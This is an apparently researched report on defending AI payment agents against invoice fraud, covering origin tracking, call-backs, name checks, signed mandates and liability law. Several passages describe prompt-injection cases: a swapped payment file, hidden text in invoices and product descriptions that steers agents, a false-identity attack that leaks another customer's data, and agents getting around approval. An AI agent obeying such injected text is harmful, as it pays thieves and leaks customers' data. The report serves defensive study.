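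Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs with endorsement on. Only 423 of those runs used attacks that the plan could have carried out, so the overall rate is misleadingly low. Both successes came from the same case, in which the user told the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Turning endorsement off blocked the attack, but it would also block the payment if the file were genuine.

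Garby and colleagues regard this as a general limit of origin tracking, since CaMeL's designers had run into the same case. The manufacturer would have the same problem if it endorsed whatever account number an invoice gives. It could instead endorse amounts but never account numbers, so that a fake invoice could overcharge it but not change the payee.

All of this depends on correct labels. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter treated an untrusted value as trusted once a program had inserted it into longer text. In a payment system, that fault could remove the "untrusted" label from a fraudster's account number. Their own interpreter has computer-checked proofs that rule out this class of error, but someone still has to label the original sources correctly.

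Automatic labelling isn't yet good enough to rely on. On 20 real tools, PACT identified a field's role correctly 87.1% of the time and a value's origin 77.4% of the time. A company with one payment tool has only a few fields, so it can label them by hand.

An agent needs a different plan to pay a supplier that really has changed banks, because the new account number isn't yet in the company's records. CaMeLoT can check the order of steps in a plan before the agent runs any of them. Nikolaou and colleagues used it to require human approval before an agent cut a computer off from the network. In their main test, it caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. This gap was expected, because they had chosen rules that CaMeL can't easily express.

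The manufacturer could use the same kind of rule to reject any plan that pays a new account before someone has confirmed it. The rule can ensure that confirmation comes first, but not that the person confirming the account contacts the real supplier.

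## Independent confirmation before money moves

The manufacturer's software can hold the £48,000 payment because the account is new, but someone still has to find out whose account it is. The invoice can't establish this, because it is both the request for payment and the only evidence that the account belongs to the supplier. A safe approval chain requires proof from a source other than the request, whether the request arrives as an invoice, an email or a video call.

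### What makes a confirmation independent

Out-of-band confirmation provides that proof only if the fraudster can't interfere with it, so it has to use a different channel from the request. If a fraudster has taken over the supplier's mailbox, an email to the supplier's correct address will reach the fraudster, who can reply that the new account is genuine.

The company must also use contact details that it held before the request arrived, because a phone number on a forged invoice probably leads to the forger. The Arup employee moved from email to a video call, but the fraudsters had arranged the call too. Finally, whoever makes the decision must not have relied on the same document as the agent, which rules out a manager who has read only the agent's report on the invoice.

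The chance of a loss is

P(fraudster is paid) = P(fake passes matching) × P(confirmation fails | fake passed matching).

Calling the number on the fake invoice adds almost nothing, because the last term is then close to 1. If the employee instead calls a number from the company's files, the thief would need to control the supplier's telephone as well as its mailbox.

### Calling the supplier back

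When an invoice or email gives new bank details, an employee should phone the supplier on the number in the company's records. The supplier should read out the new account number, not just confirm that it has changed banks. If the supplier really has changed banks but a thief has altered the account number in its message, a simple yes would approve the thief's account.

A call-back to the phone number on file catches someone impersonating an honest supplier, even from the supplier's own email account. It misses a dishonest supplier, who will confirm the bank account, and it fails if someone has already replaced the number. The call takes a few minutes, but the payment may have to wait a day or more for the right person to answer.

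In *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week*, the UK's Payment Systems Regulator similarly tells consumers who get a call from their "bank" asking for money to hang up and contact the bank through its public details. Public details are also a reasonable starting point for a new supplier, because the paying company has no earlier number on file.

The amount of fraud that call-backs prevent is hard to measure. UK Finance counts only cases in which the victim lost money, so its figures leave out any fraud that a call-back stopped.

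An agent with a telephone tool could make the confirmation call itself. Ordinary software would have to dial the number on file, so that the model couldn't use one from the invoice.

### Bank checks on the payee's name

A bank can supply evidence without waiting for the supplier to reply. Before a payment, the payer's bank checks whether the payee's name matches the name on the account. British banks call this service Confirmation of Payee, and the EU calls its version verification of payee. According to the European Central Bank's *Instant Payments Regulation*, the EU check returns "match", "close match", "no match" or "other". It became compulsory in the euro area on 9 October 2025 and returns a result within five seconds.

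*Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service*, from Latvia's central bank, describes the fraud the check should catch, in which a criminal gives the name of a payee the victim knows but a different account number. The £48,000 invoice does this. The check can help even when the company's own records are false, as in Baltimore, where the receiving bank noticed that the names didn't match.

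The payee's name has to come from the company's records. If the agent copies both the name and the account number from the invoice, a match shows only that the invoice is consistent with itself.

*Instant Payments Regulation (IPR)*, from the Dutch payments association Betaalvereniging Nederland, explains that if the payee's name doesn't match the account, the bank must warn the payer that the money may reach someone else, but the payer can still go ahead. In a survey of just over 2,000 people reported in Finextra's *Millions of Brits risking fraud by ignoring Confirmation of Payee warnings*, 8% admitted to going ahead after a warning without any further check.

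A company can be stricter with an agent by having its software hold every payment that doesn't return a full match. The hold should include close matches, because the bank displays the correct name for these and the payer can copy it into the payment order. An agent that did so would get a match on its second attempt, although nobody had checked whether the named company was the right one.

The name check also, by design, misses some fraud. A thief may hold an account in a name very like the supplier's, and if the payer intends to pay someone who turns out to be a fraudster, the name will match.

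### Whether name checks have reduced fraud

British losses to authorised push payment fraud have changed as one would expect if name checks worked. The table groups UK Finance's figures, which cover personal and business accounts, by whether the money reached the intended payee.

| Type of fraud | 2020 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal redirected money meant for a genuine payee | £220.2m | £139.3m | −37% |
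| The victim paid the intended payee, who was a fraudster | £200.5m | £437.2m | +118% |

Name checks can help with the first kind and do little about the second. But banks also introduced warnings and better detection software over these years, and criminals may have moved to frauds the checks don't catch. UK Finance has no comparable figures from before 2020, so fraud before and after the checks began can't be directly compared.

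Businesses seem to have benefited less than consumers. Between 2020 and 2025, invoice and mandate scams fell by 63% on personal accounts but by only 33% on business accounts. UK Finance points out that businesses regularly make large genuine payments, which makes a fraudulent one harder to spot.

The regulator's conclusions are modest. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Confirmation of Payee* (2021) found that the first phase of the service had reduced accidentally misdirected payments and had probably prevented a larger rise in scams. Seven months later, its *Confirmation of Payee* (2022) reported only "some evidence" that the service had curbed the growth of some types of fraud.

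A more recent evaluation can't settle the question. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that the monthly value of these scams over Faster Payments, the UK's near-instant transfer system, was about 21% lower in the year after October 2024 than in 2023. Banks became legally obliged to reimburse most victims in October 2024, and Frontier concludes that this was a key cause of the fall. But Frontier's presentation of the findings, *Independent APP scams evaluation*, lists Confirmation of Payee as outside the study's scope.

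Some claims in the trade press are much stronger. Finextra's *What Australia’s Confirmation of Payee means for the future of fraud prevention* says investment scams in Britain have fallen by 30% since the service began. UK Finance's figures show that losses to investment scams were about the same in 2023 as in 2020, and had doubled by 2025. The same Finextra article reports an 81% fall in Dutch impersonation fraud, while FinTech Global's *EU instant payment rules* applies the 81% to all fraud and attributes the figure to Tietoevry Banking, a software vendor.

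In Latvia, 68% of people surveyed had noticed the new check, and half of those said such services had helped prevent incorrect transfers. Their answers don't show whether those transfers involved fraud or typing errors. The check is cheap enough to justify on this evidence, but a company shouldn't use it instead of the phone call.

### Two people, a delay and a limit

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes two-person approval in its catalogue of security controls. The control, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, requires two authorised individuals to approve a chosen action before it can run. It is mainly a defence against insiders, and NIST suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. NIST also advises caution in using it where public safety depends on an immediate response, which is seldom the case for supplier invoices.

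An agent and a manager don't meet a requirement for approval by two individuals, because the agent isn't an individual. Two managers would meet it, but if both look only at a fake invoice, both will probably approve the payment.

The second person is more useful when the company changes a supplier's record, because one false entry can redirect every later payment. *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change* reproduces a related NIST control, under which two qualified people must approve and implement changes to selected information. They are supposed to judge whether the new entry correctly carries out an approved change. If nobody has verified the account, they could enter the fraudster's account number correctly and still satisfy the control. One of them therefore has to call the supplier, and the other should check which phone number the caller dialled and who answered. This can add hours if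 the second person is busy.

A waiting period delays the first payment to a new account, perhaps by a day. This gives a colleague time to raise a doubt and prevents a fraudster from gaining an advantage by rushing the payment. On its own, the delay only postpones the loss. The real supplier probably won't complain until the invoice is overdue, which could be weeks later, so the company has to call the supplier during the waiting period.

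Banks have less freedom to delay payments than their customers do. UK Finance (2022) complained that the legal deadline of one day after a customer starts a payment left banks too little time to dissuade vulnerable customers from paying. The UK has since legislated on delayed payments, but Frontier's evaluation excluded that legislation too. The manufacturer can hold an invoice until its due date without causing problems, but a longer delay would leave an honest supplier waiting for its money.

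An amount threshold holds large payments for a person to review. This limits the worst losses, but many frauds fall below the threshold. A threshold of £50,000 would miss both the £48,000 invoice and the average business payment in the 2025 invoice scams, about £13,400. Lowering it to £10,000 would catch both but would also delay many genuine bills. Like a daily budget, a threshold needs a running total to catch a large bill split into small ones.

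EU rules agreed in late 2025 will require payment firms to offer customers spending limits and blocking measures, according to Linklaters' *Payments in 2026* (2026). The rules will also extend name checks to all wire transfers.

### What official guidance asks of companies with agents

The clearest official rules on human approval of agents' actions are in the joint guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies published in May 2026. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. They should classify each action by its likely impact and how easily it can be reversed. An agent should never carry out a high-impact action before a person approves it.

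An agent that has accepted a false account number has no reason to treat the payment as doubtful. If the manufacturer tells its agent to ask for help when in doubt, the agent will pay the £48,000 without asking.

The agencies recommend that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. Approval by several agents gives less protection if they run on similar models or read the same file. The agencies also advise companies to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Under a strict reading, the manufacturer's agent could prepare the £48,000 payment but not release it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated this advice in an August notice after an incident in which an agent behaved unexpectedly.

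Other Australian guidance deals with agents that try to get around approval. Digital NSW's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025), from the New South Wales government, tells an agent's owner to define what the agent may do alone, what needs approval and what only people may do, and to prevent the agent from changing these limits. The federal Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum* calls for safeguards that agents can't bypass, with escalation procedures and human reviews at each decision point. If a company followed this literally, its staff would have to approve a very large number of routine steps.

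The joint guidance tells companies to confirm critical details against multiple sources. A call-back would satisfy this, but the guidance doesn't mention call-backs or payee name checks. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority was still considering in March whether agent payments need new rules, according to Payment Expert's *FCA eyes rule change as agentic AI comes to payments* (2026).

### Which payments a person should review

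Suppose a company receives 2,000 invoices a month, that 20 of them involve a new payee or changed bank details, and that one of those 20 is fraudulent.

| | Review every invoice | Review new or changed accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices to review | 2,000 | 20 |
| Time for each | 3 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Total time | 100 hours | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| Share that are fraudulent | 0.05% | 5% |

The smaller queue leaves time for a phone call in every case. It also gives the reviewer a realistic chance of finding a problem. A person who reviews all 2,000 will probably start approving by routine, as many of Claude Code's users seem to have done when they approved 93% of its requests.

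Ordinary software should choose the twenty by comparing each account with those the company has paid before. If the agent chose them, the text of a fake invoice could persuade it to leave that invoice out of the queue. A detector's alarm could add an invoice to the queue, even though most alarms are false. A clean result shouldn't remove one, because a fake can pass undetected.

This queue misses fraud that uses a familiar account, so the company still needs to match invoices with orders and deliveries, and to have a person review unusually large payments.

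### What the reviewer needs to see

Because an accurate summary can leave out that the account is new, the reviewer needs to see the original invoice and the transaction that the software will send to the bank. For a changed account, the screen should show:

- the payee's name, full account number and amount, taken from the payment request
- the account the company paid last time
- the document that supplied the new account number
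- the result of the bank's name check
- the supplier's phone number from the company's records, with the date someone last changed it

Software should assemble this screen from the company's records and the payment request. The joint guidance recommends that agents show where key parts of their answers came from, but a model could name the wrong source, so the software, not the model, should record the sources.

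The reviewer also needs a way to hold a payment without rejecting it. If the only choices are approve and reject, a reviewer who can't reach the supplier has to risk either paying a thief or rejecting a legitimate bill. The form could keep the approval button locked until the reviewer enters the name of the person who confirmed the account. If the amount or account changes after approval, the software should cancel the approval and request a new one.

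### The £48,000 invoice, control by control

Suppose the manufacturer's supplier records are correct, and it requires a second approver for payments above £50,000, calls suppliers about changed accounts, checks names with the bank and waits a day before first paying any new account.

| Step | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amount threshold | £48,000 is below £50,000 | No second approver |
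| Comparison with past payments | The company has never paid this account | Held for review |
| Call to the number on file | The supplier says it hasn't changed banks | Stopped |
| Bank's name check | Would probably return "no match" | Not reached |
| One-day wait | Would delay the payment | Not reached |

The call-back is the first control that stops the fraud. The earlier comparison only holds the payment, and would also hold it if the supplier really had changed banks. In that case, the supplier would read out the new account number, two employees would update the record, and the £48,000 would go out a day or so later.

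If an employee skips the call, the next effective safeguard is the name check, provided the software holds the payment when the names don't match. The one-day wait doesn't help unless someone uses it to make the missed call.

Fraud is harder to catch when the fraudster has already changed both the bank account and the phone number in the supplier's record. The comparison with past payments would still put the invoice on hold, but the employee would then call the fraudster, who would confirm the account. The company can prevent this by protecting contact details as strictly as bank details. If the phone number has changed recently, the employee should call the old one.

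## Proving what the customer authorised: signed mandates and payment law

After an agent pays the wrong party, the customer, the bank and the company that supplied the agent may disagree about what the customer had allowed. The bank's records will show valid credentials, which don't settle the question. Several payment companies want to settle it with mandates. A mandate, in this sense, is a digitally signed record of what a customer allowed an agent to buy or pay. (In UK Finance's "invoice and mandate scams", the word means an ordinary instruction to a bank.)

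A digital signature is a code that software computes from a document and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key produced the signature and that the document has not changed since.

### A purchase the customer approves in person

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. In April 2026 it released version 0.2 and gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that writes open standards. PYMNTS reports that a FIDO working group will review and develop it further, so the details may change.

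AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides a purchase among five roles. A shopping agent finds the product and builds the order. The merchant sells the product, and its payment processor collects the money. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the customer's payment details. The customer reads and approves the mandates on a screen called the trusted surface. Language models may handle communication in every role except the trusted surface, but all checks must run in ordinary software.

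When the customer is present, the purchase goes through six steps:

1. The agent and the merchant put together an order, and the merchant signs the checkout, which lists the items and prices.
2. The agent chooses a payment method and drafts two mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the customer is buying. The payment mandate covers the payee, the amount and the payment method.
3. The trusted surface shows both mandates to the customer, who approves them, for example with a fingerprint. The surface then signs them.
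4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a payment token for this purchase.
5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the merchant, which checks that the mandate matches the order it signed.
6. The payment processor checks that the payment mandate belongs to the same order and processes the payment. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts.

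Both mandates contain the same hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from the merchant's signed checkout C:

hash in checkout mandate = hash in payment mandate = H(C)

If someone raises the price after the customer approves, H(C) changes and the checks fail.

The card network may also receive the payment mandate. It can verify the signature, payee, amount and payment method. To protect privacy, it sees only the hash of the order, not the items. The network can therefore confirm that the customer approved paying this merchant $199, but not that the customer wanted these shoes.

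The strength of the customer's signature as evidence depends on who holds the key. In one version, the customer has a credential from an outside issuer. In the other, the company that provides the agent signs after asking the customer, so the merchant has to trust that the company asked.

### Purchases made while the customer is away

A customer who wants an agent to buy concert tickets the moment they go on sale signs open mandates, which set limits but don't name a final order. The agent later uses its own key, which the open mandates must specify, to sign closed mandates for a particular order.

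| Record | Customer present | Customer absent | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | Merchant signs | Merchant signs | Merchant |
| Checkout mandate | Customer signs the final order | Customer signs the limits, agent signs the final order | Merchant |
| Payment mandate | Customer signs the final payment | Customer signs the limits, agent signs the final payment | Credential provider, payment processor and sometimes the network |

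The limits can include a list of payees, a price range and a total budget, which are much the same tests as in the manufacturer's payment rules. But here the customer fixes the limits by signing them, and companies apply them outside the agent's own software.

A sample in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lets an agent buy one pair of limited-edition trainers in one size, from one merchant, for at most $200, within an hour. The agent finds them for $199. An attacker who fully controlled this agent could do little more than make it pay an extra dollar. But the protocol also permits loose limits, and if a customer allows any shop and a $1,000 budget, their signature covers many bad purchases too.

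The budget test works only if somebody keeps the running total. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* forbids the shopping agent from signing a second closed mandate under the same open one until it receives a rejection of the first. The document gives this duty to the non-deterministic part of the agent, which runs on a language model and is the part an attacker can mislead. Credential providers and networks may also reject overlapping attempts but aren't required to.

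The documentation is also inconsistent about units. It defines the maximum price in cents, but one example gives it as 100.50. A developer who mixed up dollars and cents could set a limit a hundred times too high, and every signature would still be valid.

AP2 would not yet solve the manufacturer's problem with the £48,000 invoice. Its first version supported card payments, with bank transfers planned for later. AP2 also identifies a payee by an ID, a name and sometimes a website, but not by a bank account. A mandate to pay the supplier would still need a reliable record of which account belongs to the supplier.

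### The card networks' schemes

Mastercard developed a similar scheme, Verifiable Intent, with Google. Mastercard describes it as a tamper-resistant record of what the user authorised and says it works with AP2 and other protocols. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, explains that the record ties the user to a key, states the limits and shows each party only the part that party needs. A card issuer can then check the limits itself instead of relying on the agent company's logs. The Paypers adds that when the customer is absent, the merchant can use the record to decide whether to ask for further confirmation. Mastercard also offers "agentic tokens", card credentials with controls on individual transactions.

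EMVCo, which is owned by six card networks including Visa and Mastercard, is working on spending limits that cover several purchases. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a customer who lets an agent spend $300 a month on groceries. The first three purchases may stay within the limit and the fourth may take the total over it, even though the card is valid and the shop has done nothing wrong. EMVCo proposes shared "Intent Services" that would let the companies involved look up the current state of the customer's permission. These services could supply the running total that AP2's budget test needs.

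The proposal is still at an early stage. According to Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question*, EMVCo published the draft on 1 September 2026, took comments until the end of that month and imposed no new duties on merchants. EMVCo may later add standard ways to identify agents and label their transactions.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol has a narrower purpose. Agentic Payment Research's *Protocol Deep Dive*, a secondary source, describes it as a way for a merchant's server to verify that a request comes from a genuine agent. This helps against impostors, but the Grok account that Bankrbot obeyed was genuine.

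### A valid mandate for the wrong purchase

A signature protects a transaction after the agent has decided what to buy. In *Whispers of Wealth* (January 2026), Debi, Zhu and Gupta tested the effect of misleading the agent before that point. They built a shopping system on AP2's earlier design, in which the customer approved an intent mandate, a cart mandate and a payment mandate. Four agents, all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, acted as the shopping agent, merchant, payment processor and credential provider. The customer was present, and every trial used the same request for outdoor basketball shoes.

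In the "Branded Whisper" attack, a dishonest merchant hid an instruction in a product description. The shopping agent ranked that merchant's product first in all ten trials, whereas it ranked products by relevance in ten trials without the attack. The merchant's product clearly contradicted the customer's stated preferences in six of the attacked trials. In the other four it partly fitted the request, so the effect of the instruction is harder to isolate.

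In the "Vault Whisper" attack, a dishonest user tried to get another customer's stored data by giving a false identity. The system disclosed the data in two of ten trials and partly attempted to do so in three more. The attack strictly fits Siu and colleagues' definition of a confused deputy, because the agent had a right to data that the user did not. It also resembles Meta's account recovery failure. A deterministic check that returned only the logged-in customer's records would have stopped the attack.

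The rates are imprecise because there were so few trials. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as about 69%, and two out of ten with anything from about 3% to 56%. The model dates from 2025, and newer ones resist injection better. Debi and colleagues measured the product's rank but not whether customers bought it, and in this version of the protocol the customer still had to approve the cart.

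Their main argument doesn't depend on the exact rates. The signatures guarantee that the mandate allows a purchase, but a misled agent can still choose an allowed purchase that the customer wouldn't want, and every check will pass.

When the customer is present, L contains only the order on the screen, so the customer's review is the last safeguard. A customer who sees only the agent's top choice has little to compare it with. The high approval rates for Claude Code's prompts also suggest that people will stop reading these screens closely if they see many of them.

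Debi and colleagues recommend filtering text from outside sources and using software separate from the model to check sensitive tool calls. The evidence favours the checks, since Ma and colleagues' adaptive attacks often got past PIGuard, one of the filters Debi and colleagues name.

Version 0.2 of AP2 came out three months after the paper. Its designers don't mention the paper on the protocol's security page, but they share its premise that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker. They acknowledge that an injected instruction could lead an agent to choose a malicious product, but say the limits in the mandate cap the damage. They also cite the merchant's signature, which offers no protection when the merchant is the attacker.

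The new open mandates make the cap effective for purchases made in the customer's absence, provided the limits are tight. But the shopping agent drafts the mandates, so if someone has already misled it, it can propose a loose limit or the wrong shop, and the customer has to notice the problem before signing.

An agent might propose a fake shop. For example, the shoe brand Russell & Bromley closed its website in 2026 after a takeover, and fraudsters set up copies. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary of 2 December 2026 by Arzu Abbasova for the British security think tank RUSI, reports that ChatGPT included some of the copies in answers to shopping questions. If a fake shop joined AP2, it could sign its own checkout, and a customer who trusted the agent's suggestion could sign a valid mandate to pay it.

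After a bad purchase, the mandates and receipts together prove what each party saw and approved. AP2's specification leaves dispute resolution to others. Payment law and the card networks' rules decide who bears the loss.

### A small firm's invoice under UK law

RUSI's main example is a very small business whose agent pays routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden instructions to use new bank details, and the agent pays the fraudster. The owner never saw the instructions or approved the payment. British law offers two ways to recover the money, but neither fits this case.

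The Payment Services Regulations 2017 require a bank to refund an unauthorised payment promptly. A payment counts as authorised only if the customer consented to it, but the customer can consent in advance rather than approve each payment. The bank can argue that the customer consented by telling the agent to pay invoices. The customer can reply that permission to pay known suppliers at verified accounts doesn't include permission to pay a stranger. The regulations contain no rule on which of these permissions a customer gives when setting up an agent.

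A signed mandate could settle this argument in favour of either the owner or the bank. If it allowed payments only to listed accounts, the owner would not have consented to a payment to any other account. If it were looser and allowed any payment below £1,000, the bank would have proof that the owner had consented to a payment under that limit.

The other route is the reimbursement scheme for authorised push payment fraud. It covers consumers, charities and microenterprises, so this business qualifies. But the rules define the fraud as using dishonesty to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer" into paying an unintended recipient. Here the fraudster manipulated software, so the bank can argue that nobody deceived the owner, who never read the invoice. The owner can reply that deceiving the agent amounts to deceiving the person it works for.

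The owner's argument seems fairer. If the owner had read an invoice with a false account number and paid it personally, the scheme would probably have covered the loss. Under the other reading, using an agent would remove that protection even though the fraud and the loss were the same. But a court might not stretch the definition of "consumer" to include a program.

According to Sakharova, in *The PSR's new fraud refund rules*, payment firms must refund fraud victims within five days, up to £85,000. Linklaters notes that the requirement applies to Faster Payments transfers, with limited exceptions. Middleton, Kopra and French, in *Mitigating APP fraud through behavioural economics*, report that victims received £112 million in the scheme's first nine months.

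The £48,000 invoice is below the cap, but the manufacturer is too large to qualify. A microenterprise has fewer than ten staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million, while the manufacturer allows itself to spend £200,000 a day.

The law firm Freshfields (2026) suggests that regulators might apply the reimbursement scheme to agents by analogy, since no guidance yet covers them. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, expects new rules on consent and liability.

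### The same questions in the United States and the EU

In the United States, the trade publication Digital Transactions describes a consumer who lets an AI assistant manage some finances. Someone hijacks the assistant and makes it transfer a large sum, and the bank sees valid credentials. The article finds no established framework for dividing the loss among the customer, the agent and the bank.

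The Electronic Fund Transfer Act protects American consumers from a transfer that someone else initiates without actual authority and that brings the consumer no benefit. This protection doesn't cover transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the means of access, unless the consumer has told the bank that the person's transfers are no longer authorised. If a court treated the AI agent as such a person, the consumer could be left with the loss. If it instead treated the agent as the consumer's own tool, the bank could argue that the consumer made the transfer. The consumer's best answer is that the fraudster initiated the transfer and that the consumer never gave the fraudster access.

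The Act covers accounts that people hold for personal or household purposes, so it would not help the manufacturer. Business transfers generally fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted. If the bank and the business agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure, and the bank follows it in good faith, the business usually bears the loss even from an unauthorised order. An agent with valid credentials would pass such a procedure. Article 4A also lets a bank pay by account number when the name and number belong to different people, as long as the bank doesn't know that they do. Both rules favour the bank in a case like the £48,000 invoice.

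The EU's second Payment Services Directive, which the British regulations of 2017 put into UK law, also makes authorisation depend on the payer's consent. Under Article 72, a bank's record that somebody used a payment instrument isn't necessarily enough to prove that the payer authorised the payment. By the same reasoning, a valid signature from an agent's key should be strong but not conclusive evidence. Article 88 treats a payment as correctly executed if it reaches the account number in the order, even if a company's agent supplied a thief's number.

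European and British rules also require strong customer authentication, meaning at least two proofs of identity, for many electronic payments. Pinsent Masons argues that these rules suit payments that people start themselves, not a series of payments by an agent. For remote payments, the rules generally tie authentication to a specific amount and payee, but a customer who signs an open mandate in AP2 authenticates before the agent has found either.

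The EU package agreed in late 2025 changes some liability rules. ThreatMark's *Liability Moves Upstream*, a bulletin from a fraud-detection company, reports that payment firms will have to reimburse victims of criminals who impersonate their bank. Online platforms that fail to remove reported fraudulent content may have to compensate payment firms. The new reimbursement duty would not seem to cover RUSI's example, because the fake invoice appears to come from a supplier rather than a bank.

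### Who should bear the loss

Customers choose to use an agent and set its limits, and a business also keeps its own supplier records. Bearing the loss would give customers a reason to sign narrow mandates, keep allowlists and phone suppliers about changed accounts. This argument is good for a large company but weak for a consumer, who can't inspect the model or test how well it resists injection. RUSI notes that Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, warned customers in October about "rogue agents" and the risk of a "liability transfer".

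Banks can spread losses over many customers and control some of the last safeguards. Making them pay for losses would encourage them to check names, delay first payments and close fraudsters' accounts faster. Callsign, which sells fraud detection, notes that Britain's scheme splits the cost equally between the sending and receiving banks, so the thief's bank also has a reason to act. Banks might also refuse payments from agents that don't present a signed mandate. Freshfields expects payment firms to need the customer's original instruction and the agent's history to tell normal activity from fraud.

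But a bank doesn't see the invoice that misled the agent, and Callsign notes that an agent with standing authorisation can pass every check. Stricter rules for one payment method may also push criminals to another. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Authorized Push Payment Fraud a National Security Risk to UK, Report Finds*, RUSI researchers expected the reimbursement rules to make debit cards more popular for moving the proceeds of fraud.

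The agent's provider decides how the agent reads documents and which fields those documents can fill in, so one repair by the provider can protect every customer. Liability would encourage providers to settle the agent's plan before it reads an invoice, keep outside text from choosing the payee and retain full logs. Similarly, in ordinary fraud, the Payments Association (2026), which represents the payments industry, complains that reimbursement rules act only at the final stage, though many scams begin on online platforms. The EU's new liability for platforms partly addresses the same complaint.

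Providers could fairly object to paying for every loss, because a provider can't know that a supplier's account number is false when the customer's own records contain it. If made to pay, providers might charge more or refuse to handle payments for small firms. Several companies may also share the provider's role, with one supplying the model and another the software around it.

Splitting every loss equally can weaken the incentive to prevent fraud. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider could spend £300,000 a year on a safer design that would prevent 20 frauds of £23,000 each, or £460,000 in losses. A provider that bore the full loss would save money by adopting the design. If it bore half, it would avoid only £230,000 in losses and would lose money by adopting it.

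It would make more sense to assign the loss according to what failed. If a payment broke the signed limits, the company that should have checked them would pay. If hidden text steered the agent within those limits, the agent's provider would pay. If a business let someone corrupt its supplier records, the business would pay. A consumer shouldn't have to wait while companies argue about the cause, so the bank could refund the consumer first, then recover the money from whoever was responsible.

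The £48,000 invoice contains no hidden text, and the manufacturer's supplier records are correct. Who should bear the loss would therefore depend on who let the agent take account numbers from invoices. The provider should pay if that was its default setting, and the manufacturer should pay if it turned the setting on despite a clear warning. Mandates and receipts alone wouldn't settle this, because they don't record which documents the agent read or how it was configured, so the provider would have to record both as well.
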